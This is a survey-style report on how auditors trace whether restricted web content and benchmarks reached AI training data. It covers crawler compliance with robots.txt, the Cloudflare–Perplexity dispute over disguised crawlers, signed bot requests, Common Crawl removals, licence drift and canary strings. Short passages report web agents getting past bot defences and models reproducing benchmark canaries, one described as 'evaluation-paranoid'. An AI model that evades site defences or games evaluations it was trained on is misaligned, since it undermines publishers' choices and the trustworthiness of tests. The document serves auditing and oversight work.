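Real data show hints of such a shift. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared releases of FineWeb, the larger dataset that FineWeb-Edu is drawn from, and found that the share of tokens from sources with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. Other changes in the crawl could account for some of that drop. The share of text that a classifier rated as educational rose over a similar period, so the refusals have not made the data worse in every respect.

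None of these studies sorted sites by whether their content was dangerous, so they give no coverage figure for hazardous material. They do suggest that a refusal, or the lack of one, is very weak evidence of whether a site holds such material. On the Czech web, the largest group of sites with a refusal is online shops, which have it because Shoptet preselected the setting.

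## Whether crawlers read and obey the signals

Robots.txt works only if crawlers follow it, so researchers test compliance by posting rules on servers they control and studying later requests. The server logs the time of each request, the page requested, the visitor's IP address and its user agent, which is a short text the visitor sends to identify itself.

### Compliance experiments

A crawler that never visits a disallowed page may be obeying the rule or may never have come across the page. To tell the two apart, researchers need a comparison. They can change the rules partway through a study and see whether requests for the affected pages fall, or publish matching pairs of pages and disallow one page in each pair. Search Engine World used pairs to test 12 AI assistants. Every page contained a secret reference number, so an assistant that repeated the number must have read the page.

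Kim and others published the first large-scale study of compliance in 2025. They varied the robots.txt rules at their own institution in controlled experiments and analysed 40 days of logs, which covered 130 self-declared bots and many anonymous ones. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some categories, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt at all. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues summarise the result for AI bots as moderate compliance, with impostors responsible for some violations.

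The finding about strict rules is bad news for publishers, because most of them use the strictest rule available. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that when reputable news sites name an AI crawler in robots.txt, they bar it from the whole site 98.4% of the time.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* describes a smaller test with results for individual crawlers. The researchers built two websites, one whose robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with a wildcard and one whose robots.txt disallowed each AI crawler by name, and recorded visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed, including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched robots.txt but ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which normally fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, visited once, unprompted, and didn't read robots.txt.

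The researchers then asked apps in ChatGPT's store to open pages on the test sites. The apps relied on 23 crawlers run by outside companies. Only one read and obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested the file. So the best-known training crawlers followed robots.txt more reliably than the obscure crawlers, although the test used two small sites with basic text, which operators had little reason to cheat to get.

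Tests have produced conflicting results even for ChatGPT-User, a single well-documented crawler. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues report that it fetched a page in a directory they had disallowed. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues report that Cloudflare's engineers found no such problem when they tested it on new websites.

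| Test | Date | What ChatGPT-User did |
|---|---|---|
| *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, prompted visit | November 2024 | Read robots.txt and stopped |
| Cui and colleagues | 28 March 2025 | Read robots.txt, then fetched the disallowed page |
| Corral and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Read robots.txt and stopped |

In the log that Cui and colleagues published, the requests for robots.txt and the page have the same timestamp, to the second, so the software may have fetched the page without waiting to interpret the rules. It may also have matched the paths incorrectly, because their file disallowed only one directory, while the other tests closed the whole site. One logged visit isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

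Companies also differ on whether robots.txt applies to user-initiated visits. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's documentation now warns that the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each visit. Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, takes the same view of Perplexity-User. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt. A ChatGPT-User visit to a disallowed page therefore doesn't break OpenAI's current rules, and an auditor can learn little about training from it, because OpenAI uses GPTBot for that purpose.

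PPC Land also reports a finding by TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed addresses. PPC Land warns that a low count of such violations may reflect only a crawler's obscurity, since a new crawler has few rules to break if few sites have a rule against it.

### Impostors and undeclared crawlers

All these studies depend on knowing who sent a request, and the user agent is weak evidence of that because any program can call itself GPTBot. If a scraper does so and ignores robots.txt, the log makes it look as if OpenAI ignored the rule. If OpenAI's own crawler obeyed the rule, it never requested the disallowed page, so the log has no entry that could correct the impression.

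Researchers can compare the visitor's IP address with the company's published list, if there is one. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* covers 21 user agents that belong to real crawlers, and at the time the companies published addresses for nine of them. For the others, including ClaudeBot and Bytespider, the researchers searched online for reports of the same name coming from the same range of addresses. Matching reports make impersonation less likely but don't rule it out.

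The opposite error is harder to measure. A crawler that presents itself as an ordinary browser doesn't appear in any count of AI crawlers, so a company could score perfectly on compliance while using one to collect disallowed pages. The newest web agents, programs in which a language model operates a browser, make this disguise easier because some run on the user's own computer. In one experiment, researchers sent six such agents to decoy sites protected by robots.txt, CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles and Cloudflare's free tools, and some got past every defence.

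However, the researchers could distinguish all six agents from human visitors, and from one another, by combining details of their network connections, requests and browsers. The agents' disguises often made them easier to spot. A site that records only user-agent strings would have none of this evidence.

### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

The best-known accusation of undeclared crawling was made against Perplexity in August 2025. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared user agents at the firewall. Corral and colleagues investigated by registering new domains, which no search engine had indexed, and disallowing all robots. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it described their contents in detail.

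According to Corral and colleagues, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a second crawler visited that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. It changed IP addresses and networks, and none of its addresses were on Perplexity's official list. Cloudflare estimated that the declared crawler made 20 to 25 million requests a day and the disguised one 3 to 6 million, across tens of thousands of domains. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

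Perplexity first called the post a "sales pitch". Dataconomy (2025) reports that a Perplexity spokesperson said Cloudflare's screenshots showed no content had been accessed, and later that the bot wasn't Perplexity's. In a fuller reply, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), the company attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to BrowserBase, a cloud browser service with many other customers, and put its own use of the service below 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question isn't crawling, and said it neither stores such pages nor trains on them.

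If Perplexity's number is right, the company accounted for at most 1.5% of the traffic that Cloudflare blamed on it. Outsiders can't check this, because Cloudflare identified the disguised visitor using machine learning and network signals that it didn't publish in detail. The test on the new domains is stronger evidence, because Perplexity offered no other explanation in its reply for how it could describe pages on unindexed sites that had barred it. Occasional use of BrowserBase is also compatible with what Cloudflare saw in that test.

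But that test doesn't show that Perplexity gathered training data. Cloudflare's staff asked questions and Perplexity fetched pages to answer them, which is how Perplexity says its software works. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Cloudflare sells bot blocking and Perplexity's product depends on reaching pages.

### Signed requests

A visitor can copy a crawler's name but not its operator's private key. Web Bot Auth uses this to let websites check who sent a request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the design, which works as follows:

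1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
2. For each request, the crawler signs selected parts of the request with the private key. It adds the signature, a list of the signed parts, an identifier for the key and a header called Signature-Agent, which gives the operator's web address.
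3. The website reads that address, downloads the operator's key directory (or uses a stored copy) and finds the matching public key.
4. It checks the signature against the request it received. The check fails if the sender didn't have the private key, or if someone changed a signed part along the way.

An impostor might record a genuine signed request and send it again. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a working implementation that prevents this. The signature covers the site's name and the path, so it's useless on another site or page. It also expires within five minutes and contains a random value that the server accepts only once.

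Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Chowdhury reports that an IETF working group adopted the proposal as a candidate internet standard on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests in August 2025, according to Corral and colleagues. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says the company is testing the protocol with some AI agents. Search Engine Land adds that Google doesn't yet sign every request from those agents and advises site owners to keep checking IP addresses and user agents too. So an unsigned request in Google's name may still be genuine.

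The value of these signatures for auditing training data depends on whether training crawlers adopt them. ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks for users, so its signature provides no information about GPTBot. Signing is also voluntary, so a scraper disguised as Chrome can carry on as before unless sites refuse unsigned visitors, which would shut out people with ordinary browsers.

The dispute over BrowserBase points to another gap. An auditor wants to know which customer ordered the page, but a browser service's signature would identify only the service. Chowdhury describes a Cloudflare proposal for another header in which the intermediary names the company it is working for, but the website would have to trust the intermediary.

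Even a perfect signature proves only the visitor's identity. Chowdhury's system adds a signed statement of the crawler's purpose, but Chowdhury points out that this statement can be false. An operator could declare that its crawler is fetching a page for search and then train on the page anyway.

### Pages that only crawlers see

Websites can mislead too, by sending crawlers something different from what people see. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* measured how common this is in October 2024 by visiting the 10,000 most popular sites, first under an ordinary browser name and then under two of Anthropic's crawler names. Of these sites, 1,433 (14%) blocked the crawler names, and only 35 of those had also named the two crawlers in robots.txt. The true share may be higher, because another 15% of the sites turned away the study's software whatever name it used.

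In Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' test, the news and misinformation sites that turned away Anthropic's crawler names did so based only on the declared name. A crawler that identified itself honestly was refused a page that the same software could have retrieved by claiming to be Chrome.

Decoy text is harder to recognise in a dataset than a refusal, which appears as an error page or not at all. Cloudflare's Labyrinth feature feeds fake pages to crawlers, and other site owners run their own traps. In *Feeding the Crawlers*, slides for a July 2026 internet-standards meeting, Silvers (2026) describes a site built to attract bots, inspired partly by Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that delays crawlers with slow pages, and the Library of Babel, a site that offers every possible combination of 3,200 characters.

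A site can send a crawler a decoy instead of the news article that an auditor sees in a browser. An auditor who searches the training set for the article's text will then find nothing, even though the developer fetched the page and trained on the decoy. A server could also give the crawler a robots.txt file that permits all crawling and show the auditor one that forbids it, which would make an obedient developer look like a violator.

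The auditor can test for this by requesting the same address under several names, as the researchers did. The test fails against a site that checks IP addresses or signatures, because those checks reveal that the auditor isn't the real crawler. Web Bot Auth would make such checks more reliable, and so make selective content harder for outsiders to detect. The copy the crawler saved is the only dependable evidence of what it received.

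### Reading a site's traffic logs

Publishers' traffic figures need careful interpretation even when the crawlers are correctly identified. Abu-Fadel reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests over 30 days to more than 50 publisher properties tracked by ScalePost, a company that measures AI visibility. Only 0.15% of those requests were for robots.txt.

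A share of 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million requests, or about 1,000 a day for each property if spread evenly. A stored copy of the file is good for 24 hours, so a crawler needs to fetch it only once a day from each web address, however many pages it visits. If the four companies ran twelve crawlers between them, and each checked 50 sites once a day, they would make 18,000 of these requests a month, or about 0.002% of a billion. The reported figure is many times that, so the small share does not necessarily indicate neglect, although a property with several subdomains needs a separate check for each one.

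The figure doesn't show compliance either. One crawler may fetch robots.txt every few minutes while another never does, and Bytespider's visits to the test sites show that a crawler can read the rules and ignore them. To assess compliance, the auditor would need each crawler's requests for the file, the rules it received and the pages it fetched next.

With such a log and a reliable identification, an auditor can prove that a company's crawler took a disallowed page on a certain date, but not that the company trained on it. The page may have gone into a search index or an answer to one user, or a filter may have removed it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found Meta using the same user agents to gather training data and to answer users' questions, so an auditor couldn't tell the purpose from the name in the log. According to Cloudflare figures cited by Chowdhury, mixed-purpose crawlers made more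 than 36% of classified crawler requests in June 2026.

The absence of a fetch from a publisher's server log is even weaker evidence about whether a developer used the text. The developer may have used an undeclared crawler, or obtained the text from Common Crawl, a data vendor or another website. The log may also be incomplete, because a content delivery network such as Cloudflare can answer a request from its own stored copy without contacting the publisher's server.

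Cui and colleagues tested the models for signs of such hidden routes. They gave each model a sentence from an article on a site that disallowed the main AI crawlers and asked for the next sentence. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro produced a close match for 112 of 1,796 sentences, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku did so for 95.

These matches are weaker evidence than they look. The prompt for the commercial models listed words from the real next sentence and required the model to use them, so a model could sometimes get close by putting them in order. All 1,796 sentences were published before 10 May 2023, about three months before OpenAI announced GPTBot, but the researchers collected the robots.txt files in April 2024. A developer could therefore have copied the articles before their publishers refused. The researchers also acknowledge that a developer could have obtained the text under a licence or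 from a reseller, in which case the publisher's log would contain no visit from the developer's crawler.

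## Tracing restricted material from web crawl to training set

A publisher's server log records a crawler's visit but not what happens to the copy afterwards. For much of the public web, the next evidence is in Common Crawl's archive, which added 2.14 billion pages in August 2026. The archive keeps a good deal of information about each page, but developers discard most of it when they turn the pages into training text.

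### What the archive keeps

Common Crawl stores its crawls in WARC files. According to its format guide, these files hold the request that CCBot sent, the server's raw response, and metadata about the crawl. The response includes both the HTTP headers and the page's HTML, so the file preserves any TDMRep header or `noai` tag the server sent that day. Xue searched these files to count opt-outs on past pages.

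Common Crawl describes two smaller versions in another post. WAT files contain the parsed headers, links and other metadata, and WET files contain only plain text. A developer who starts from WET files has therefore lost every mark in the headers and HTML before filtering begins.

Since August 2016, Common Crawl has published the robots.txt files that CCBot fetched during each crawl, keeping them in a separate part of its archive. These collections include failed requests, as PADAS Lab's *Different annual statistics of the Common Crawl robots.txt web archives* points out. An auditor can conclude from a "not found" response that the site had no robots.txt file that day, which a missing record wouldn't show. The captures are also better evidence than a copy from another web archive because they are what CCBot itself received, though the same server may have sent something different to GPTBot.

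An auditor can retrieve one capture without downloading the rest, using a method Sebastian describes in *Downloading the robots.txt files for all .com and .co.uk domains*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list. The auditor looks up the capture in the URL index, which gives the archive file's name and the record's position and length, and then requests only those bytes.

Common Crawl truncates large files; the limit was 1 MiB until March 2025, when it was raised to 5 MiB. A check that hashes a whole PDF or image will fail on a truncated copy, even if the publisher's signature was valid.

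### Where each signal disappears

| Signal | Where the archive has it | What usually removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt rule | Separate robots.txt captures | Dropping the page's address or crawl date, without which nobody can look up the rule |
| Mark in the page's header | WARC and WAT files | Text extraction |
| Tag in the page's HTML | WARC files | Text extraction |
| Mark inside a PDF or image | The file, if the archive has all of it | Conversion to plain text or pixels |
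| Licence notice in the visible text | WARC and WET files | Filters that delete repeated passages |
| DOI in the visible text | WARC and WET files | Rewriting by a model |

The page's address and crawl date matter most because an auditor can use them to find the page in the archive and recover the marks in the first three rows, even if the dataset contains only plain text.

Removing near-copies can hide a publisher's refusal, because the surviving copy may come from another site. If a newspaper and a partner site publish the same story and the dataset keeps the partner's copy, the auditor will check the partner's robots.txt and find no refusal. Olmo 3's rule of keeping the newest copy probably makes this worse. Once the newspaper blocks CCBot, Common Crawl can make new captures only of the partner's version, so the newest copy will tend to come from the site that hasn't opted out.

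### One article from 2022 to 2024

An invented example shows how the evidence fits together.

| Date | Event | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2022 | CCBot archives a magazine article. The site's robots.txt allows it. | Common Crawl's page record and robots.txt capture |
| 2 May 2023 | The magazine disallows CCBot and sets `tdm-reservation: 1` in its page headers. | Later robots.txt captures |
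| January 2024 | A university group builds a dataset from the old archives. It keeps each page's text, address and crawl date. | The dataset |
| June 2024 | A company trains a model on the dataset. | The company's training records |

An auditor who has the dataset finds the article, reads its address and date, and checks the text against the page record. The robots.txt capture from March 2022 shows that CCBot had permission. The captures before and after 2 May 2023, perhaps two or three months apart, show that the magazine withdrew permission between them. The magazine added its TDMRep reservation on the same day it barred CCBot, so CCBot never fetched a page with the new header, and the auditor needs another source for the reservation.

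The auditor can therefore show that the university group built its dataset eight months after the refusal, and that the company trained on it thirteen months after the refusal. Whether either did anything wrong depends on which rule applies. A developer that promised to honour the preferences in place at the time of the crawl has kept its promise. Under EU law, the magazine could argue that downloading the archive in 2024 created a new copy after the reservation. The research exception in Article 3 might protect the university, but probably not the company.

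Even then, the auditor has only shown that the article was available to the company. The company's filters may have removed it before training, so the auditor needs the final training files or a log of what the company used.

Without the dataset, an auditor can establish the first two rows of the table. If the company names Common Crawl as a source, the auditor can add that the company had the opportunity to use the article. Prompting the model is unlikely to show whether it did. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on a corpus that included pages from the *New York Times* and another on a corpus that left out sites with opt-outs. They gave each model the openings of *Times* articles and measured the longest stretch it reproduced word for word. The first model scored 23.1 and the second scored 21.3. An auditor who saw only one of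 those scores couldn't tell which model had produced it.

### The dispute over removals

The magazine in the example might also ask Common Crawl to delete its 2022 copy. Real publishers have made such requests, and in November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had not carried them out.

According to PPC Land's summary, Reisner found that the archive contained millions of articles from publications that charge their readers, including the *Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist*. Many news sites send the full article to every visitor and rely on a script in the browser to check for a subscription. CCBot never runs the script, so it saves the full text.

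The *Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers in Denmark, made the same request a year later, and in December 2024 Common Crawl's attorney told the alliance that about 50% of its members' content was gone. Reisner found large quantities of articles from the *Times* and the Danish publishers still in the archive. The storage system's records suggested that nobody had modified a content file since 2016. The search tool on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained *Times* articles. More than 1,000 other domains produced similar false results, and at least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its content was gone.

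On the day the article appeared, Common Crawl's executive director denied in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that the foundation had lied to publishers or gone behind paywalls. He wrote that CCBot doesn't log in to sites or try to evade access restrictions, and that editing a WARC file after publication would break its integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves a publisher's pages out of later crawls and blocks access to the old ones through its public tools and indices. According to Skrenta, a "no captures" result reflects how the index works and doesn't confirm that the page is gone from the archive.

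The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Reisner says the articles are still in the files, and Skrenta says the files can't change. On paywalls, Reisner describes a script that CCBot never runs and Skrenta describes logins that it never attempts, so they may both be right. The attorney's 50% figure is the weak point in the reply, because it is hard to see how anyone could delete half of a publisher's articles from files that can't change. PPC Land reports that Skrenta didn't tell Reisner where such figures came from.

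An empty search result does not show that an article is absent from the archive. Hiding pages from the index also makes an audit harder, because auditors use the index to find records. Without it, they have to search the archive files directly, and a single month's crawl is hundreds of tebibytes.

Publishers have since increased the pressure on Common Crawl. In an April letter, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), the News Media Alliance, a US trade association, complained that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for removals. It asked Common Crawl to delete their content and to ban AI uses of the archive in its terms. It also criticised the opt-out registry, a public list of legal requests that Common Crawl (2025) had created to alert users of its data. The Alliance objected that the registry states only that these owners asked Common Crawl not to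 crawl them, and does not tell users to avoid their content.

In June 2026 another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the trade body demanded an end to "scraping, retaining, or sharing" members' protected content, and that its lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's statements about removals amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter but told a Common Crawl forum that the foundation was helping to develop open standards for content preferences.

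An auditor can compare the registry's domains with those in a dataset. Tobitt counts more than 900 news sites under the Alliance's entry alone. But an entry made in 2026 is weak evidence of what the owner wanted in 2019. Full deletion, which the publishers want, would also hinder audits by destroying the record of each page's headers and tags at the time CCBot collected it, unless Common Crawl kept that record and deleted only the article.

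### Opt-outs applied after the fact

Deleting a page from the archive wouldn't affect datasets that people have already built from it. A developer can deal with those by applying current refusals to old pages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe how they did this for a family of open models developed mainly at two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich:

1. They ranked web domains by how much text each one contributed to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and took the top million English domains and the top million others.
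2. In January 2025, they downloaded robots.txt from every domain on the lists that they could still reach.
3. They looked for rules against any of eleven AI-related names, including GPTBot, CCBot and Google-Extended, or against all crawlers through the wildcard.
4. They removed the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

The filter cut the English FineWeb-Edu dataset by about 8%, from 4.9 trillion to 4.5 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-2 by about 4%, from 47 trillion to 45 trillion. In the team's breakdown of the removed English documents, 82% came from sites that blocked GPTBot and 64% from sites that blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. The other 36% came from sites that blocked some AI crawler but not CCBot, so a developer who relied on CCBot following robots.txt would have kept those documents.

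In the invented example, this filter would have dropped the magazine's article, provided the site was still online in January 2025. If the magazine had closed in 2024, the article would have stayed in, because the team treated a missing robots.txt as permission. The filter also relies on the robots.txt of whoever controls the domain now, so someone who bought an expired domain could refuse or permit the use of articles they never published. The wildcard rule is debatable too, because under Kelley's draft for a shared training token, a general block on crawlers doesn't count as a statement about training.

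An auditor can check much of this because the team published its data scripts along with the models. Without the scripts, checking would have been hard, because the team trained Apertus with a variant of the Goldfish objective, which excludes some tokens from the training loss to keep the model from reciting its sources. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that it suppressed verbatim recall even of passages the model had seen 128 times. This helps protect authors' work from being reproduced, but it also removes evidence that an auditor might get by prompting the model. If a company used the same method on restricted data and published nothing, an auditor would have difficulty detecting that data through prompting.

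Leaving out opted-out pages seems to have little effect on model performance. Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Across ten general benchmarks, the models averaged 42.5 with those sites and 42.8 without them. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6. They think removing the publishers made little difference because other sites republish the articles or report the same facts.

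Medicine was an exception. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites and added the medical publishers' pages back for the last stage of training. Its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on a set of public-health and science claims rose from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter run, the PubMedQA score didn't improve. The model without opted-out pages was also worse at handling facts from tables and lists and at resisting deliberately misleading claims. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model size. More sites have opted out since January 2025, so excluding them may now reduce performance more.

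### Licences that change in reuse

Robots.txt applies to websites, but developers also download ready-made datasets, whose own licence labels have been unreliable for years. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, which also produced *Consent in Crisis*, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of datasets, and that more than half of the licences they did list were wrong.

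Mistakes like these can spread widely. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) confirmed 136,375 cases in which a code repository uses an open model from Hugging Face. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had no declared licence, the model had one 88.8% of the time.

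Where all three had a licence, whether the dataset's terms survived depended on how strict they were. Permissive licences, which require little more than credit, lasted to the end of the chain 95.1% of the time, while every stricter type did so less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms, which require anyone who adapts a work to pass on the same conditions, survived in 739 of 15,678 cases. Most of the losses happened between the dataset and the model.

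The text-search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, is labelled Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and 1,656 applications in the study use it. But of the 21 training datasets listed for it, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms. Books3, a more extreme case, contained 196,640 books from a pirate library. It circulated under the permissive MIT licence, which nobody involved had the right to grant, so an auditor who trusted the label would have cleared the whole dataset.

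These figures count changed labels, not licence breaches. Jewitt and colleagues treat an application as a derivative of the model it uses, but the code of a program that only calls a model can often have its own licence. Whether a model must carry its dataset's terms is also open to dispute. The study could follow only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models whose developers list their training data, and nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse.

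An audit should therefore check the licence at the original source and ignore the one on the copy. This may be less work than it sounds, because a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its dataset lacked. Settling the rights to a few widely used collections, such as ImageNet and The Pile, would resolve many of these cases at once.

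### Copies and rewrites without a mark

An auditor can check a licence label, but restricted text can also reach a model by routes that leave no mark of its source. People call this laundering, though it often happens without intent to deceive.

The simplest route into a training set is a copy on another site. Fan and colleagues searched their training data for documents that shared a run of 50 words or tokens with a page from nytimes.com. Applying the opt-outs reduced the share of these documents by only a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches that the researchers read were republished articles. However, a match doesn't show who copied from whom. The same search found copies of text from the health news site Medical Xpress, which had itself republished the material from elsewhere.

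Publishers worry about archives for the same reason. Techdirt's *internet archive* page reports that Nieman Lab, a journalism research site, counted more than 340 US local news sites that limit the Internet Archive's access. Larger publishers had already done so for fear that AI companies would take their articles from it. Limiting access closes one route into training sets but weakens later audits, because the Internet Archive also holds dated robots.txt files. Fan and colleagues used these files to find when the 20 domains that lost the most documents to their filter first blocked AI crawlers. They had to leave out *The Guardian* because they could not access it through the archive's interface.

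Buying data can hide its source more thoroughly, because a seller may deliver text without URLs or dates. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the *Times* and a group of regional papers have accused Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine, of scraping news and selling it to leading AI companies for training. If the accusation is true, the publishers' server logs might show Brave's visits but not who bought the articles. An auditor would need the seller's crawl logs and contracts, and a developer can write the right to see them into the purchase agreement.

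A translated copy loses the original's wording as well as its web address. If a Polish site translates an English magazine's article, no run of 50 words will match the original, and software that removes near-copies will treat the two as unrelated. An auditor could translate suspect documents back into English and compare the names, figures and order of events. But two reporters who cover the same court case will also use the same names and figures, so such a match is weaker evidence than shared wording. Paraphrases within one language raise the same difficulty.

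Synthetic text can be harder still to trace. The last stage of Apertus's pretraining included EuroBlocks, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers. A robots.txt filter works on web addresses, so it can't trace model-generated text back to the people whose writing it draws on.

When a model rewrites a particular page, the developer can still save the page's address with each rewrite. An auditor should ask for those records, because nobody is likely to reconstruct them later. When a model writes from its general knowledge, there is no single page to record, so the auditor would have to examine that model's own training data, which may belong to a different company.

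## Detecting benchmark leakage with canary strings and watermarks

Most of the marks described so far sit outside the text, in a page's address, its headers or a file's metadata, so a developer who keeps only the text loses them. Benchmark creators can put a mark in the text itself. The simplest is a canary string, a unique random string that nobody would write by accident. If it turns up in a dataset or a model's output, it came from a marked document or another source that copied the string.

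### How a canary string works

The use of canary strings spread from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models published in 2022. Each BIG-bench task contains a GUID (globally unique identifier), as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes. The GUID is an effectively unique string of 32 hexadecimal digits. Developers can search their data for it and drop every document that contains it. Auditors can search a training set for it or prompt a trained model to reproduce it.

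*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) recommends that benchmarks either include a GUID or encrypt their questions. It also recommends a task that checks whether a model has trained on the test set.

According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own strings so that developers who filter on the original would remove the newer benchmarks' questions too. This makes filtering easier for developers but makes it harder for auditors to tell which benchmark leaked, because a model that reproduces the shared part could have learned it from any of them.

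Some of the most widely used benchmarks have no canary string. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) lists four: ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues), MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). Adding a string now would mark only new copies.

### Models that recite the string

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have reproduced the BIG-bench canary string. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, found that Gemini 3 could output the string reliably and concluded that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

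If a model without web access reproduces the BIG-bench canary string, it must have seen the string in training, because it can't guess 32 hexadecimal digits. But the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation and in the files of other benchmarks, so the model could have learned it from a few such pages without seeing any BIG-bench questions.

The evidence about GPT-4 is stronger because the tester checked for benchmark tasks as well as the canary string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes the result for GPT-4-base, the version of the model before chat training, which perfectly reproduced large portions of the code for four of the 19 tasks tested. An auditor who gets the string out of a model should also give it the opening of a task and check whether the model continues it word for word.

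Google's explanation is that it doesn't filter on canary strings. A Google employee replied to the post that the company's filter looks for the benchmark questions themselves, with or without a string. The employee called this the stronger method but said they would use both. The post's author objects that such a filter misses any benchmark Google didn't think to exclude. Using both methods makes sense, since searching for the questions catches those reposted without the string, and searching for the string catches benchmarks Google doesn't know about.

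Anthropic's case is less clear. According to the same post, the company's public statements imply that it does filter on canary strings. Nobody outside the company has explained how Claude Opus 4.5 learned this one.

If a model recites a canary string, the developer didn't remove every page containing it. The auditor learns even less if the model doesn't recite the string, because the developer may have removed the marked pages, deleted the string but kept the benchmark questions, or trained on both without the model memorising the string.

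### A canary on private questions

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a canary with a written rule for deciding when a model has reproduced it. The benchmark tests whether AI agents treat people differently based on their names in hiring, lending and medical triage. It has 48 public profiles and 36 private ones, and every private profile carries a 28-character canary token.

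The software first checks a model's output for an exact match with the token, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. It then slides a 28-character window along the text and counts the single-character edits needed to turn each window into the token. The similarity score is 1 minus the number of edits divided by 28, and the software flags any score of 0.85 or more. It therefore tolerates up to four edits (1 − 4/28 = 0.857), since five would lower the score to 0.821.

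Morla and colleagues ran the check on 528 strings from prompts that never contained the token. It flagged none of them, and the highest similarity was 0.308. They calculate that the token would almost never occur by chance, but they treat all 28 characters as random. The first 22 spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary", and only the last six are arbitrary. A model that reproduced the naming pattern and filled in six random hexadecimal digits would get at least two of them right about one time in twenty, which is enough to trigger the fuzzy match. A longer random part would fix this.

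A bigger problem is that Morla and colleagues published the token in the benchmark's public repository as well as attaching it to the private profiles. They reason that a model whose developer never had access to the repository could have learned the token only from a leak of the private profiles. But a developer can hardly show that it never crawled a public page or a copy of it. Using a separate, unpublished token for the private profiles would distinguish a leak from a crawl of public data. In any case, Morla and colleagues describe the canary only as "a tripwire, not a contamination test".

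### The rank test

Asking a model to recite a string works only if the model has memorised it completely. A statistical version can pick up a fainter trace, and its false-positive rate is known in advance. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, set out the method and prove the bound. With 1,000 strings it goes as follows:

1. The benchmark's author draws 1,000 strings at random, publishes one of them in the benchmark and never publishes the other 999.
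2. Once a model is available, the auditor places each string in the same surrounding text and measures the model's loss, a number that is lower the better the model predicts the string.
3. The auditor sorts the strings from lowest loss to highest and notes the rank of the published one.

If the model never trained on the published string, nothing distinguishes that string from the other 999, and every rank is equally likely. The probability of a rank at least this good is therefore:

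**p = rank / N**

With N = 1,000 and first place, p = 0.001. Thirtieth place gives p = 0.03.

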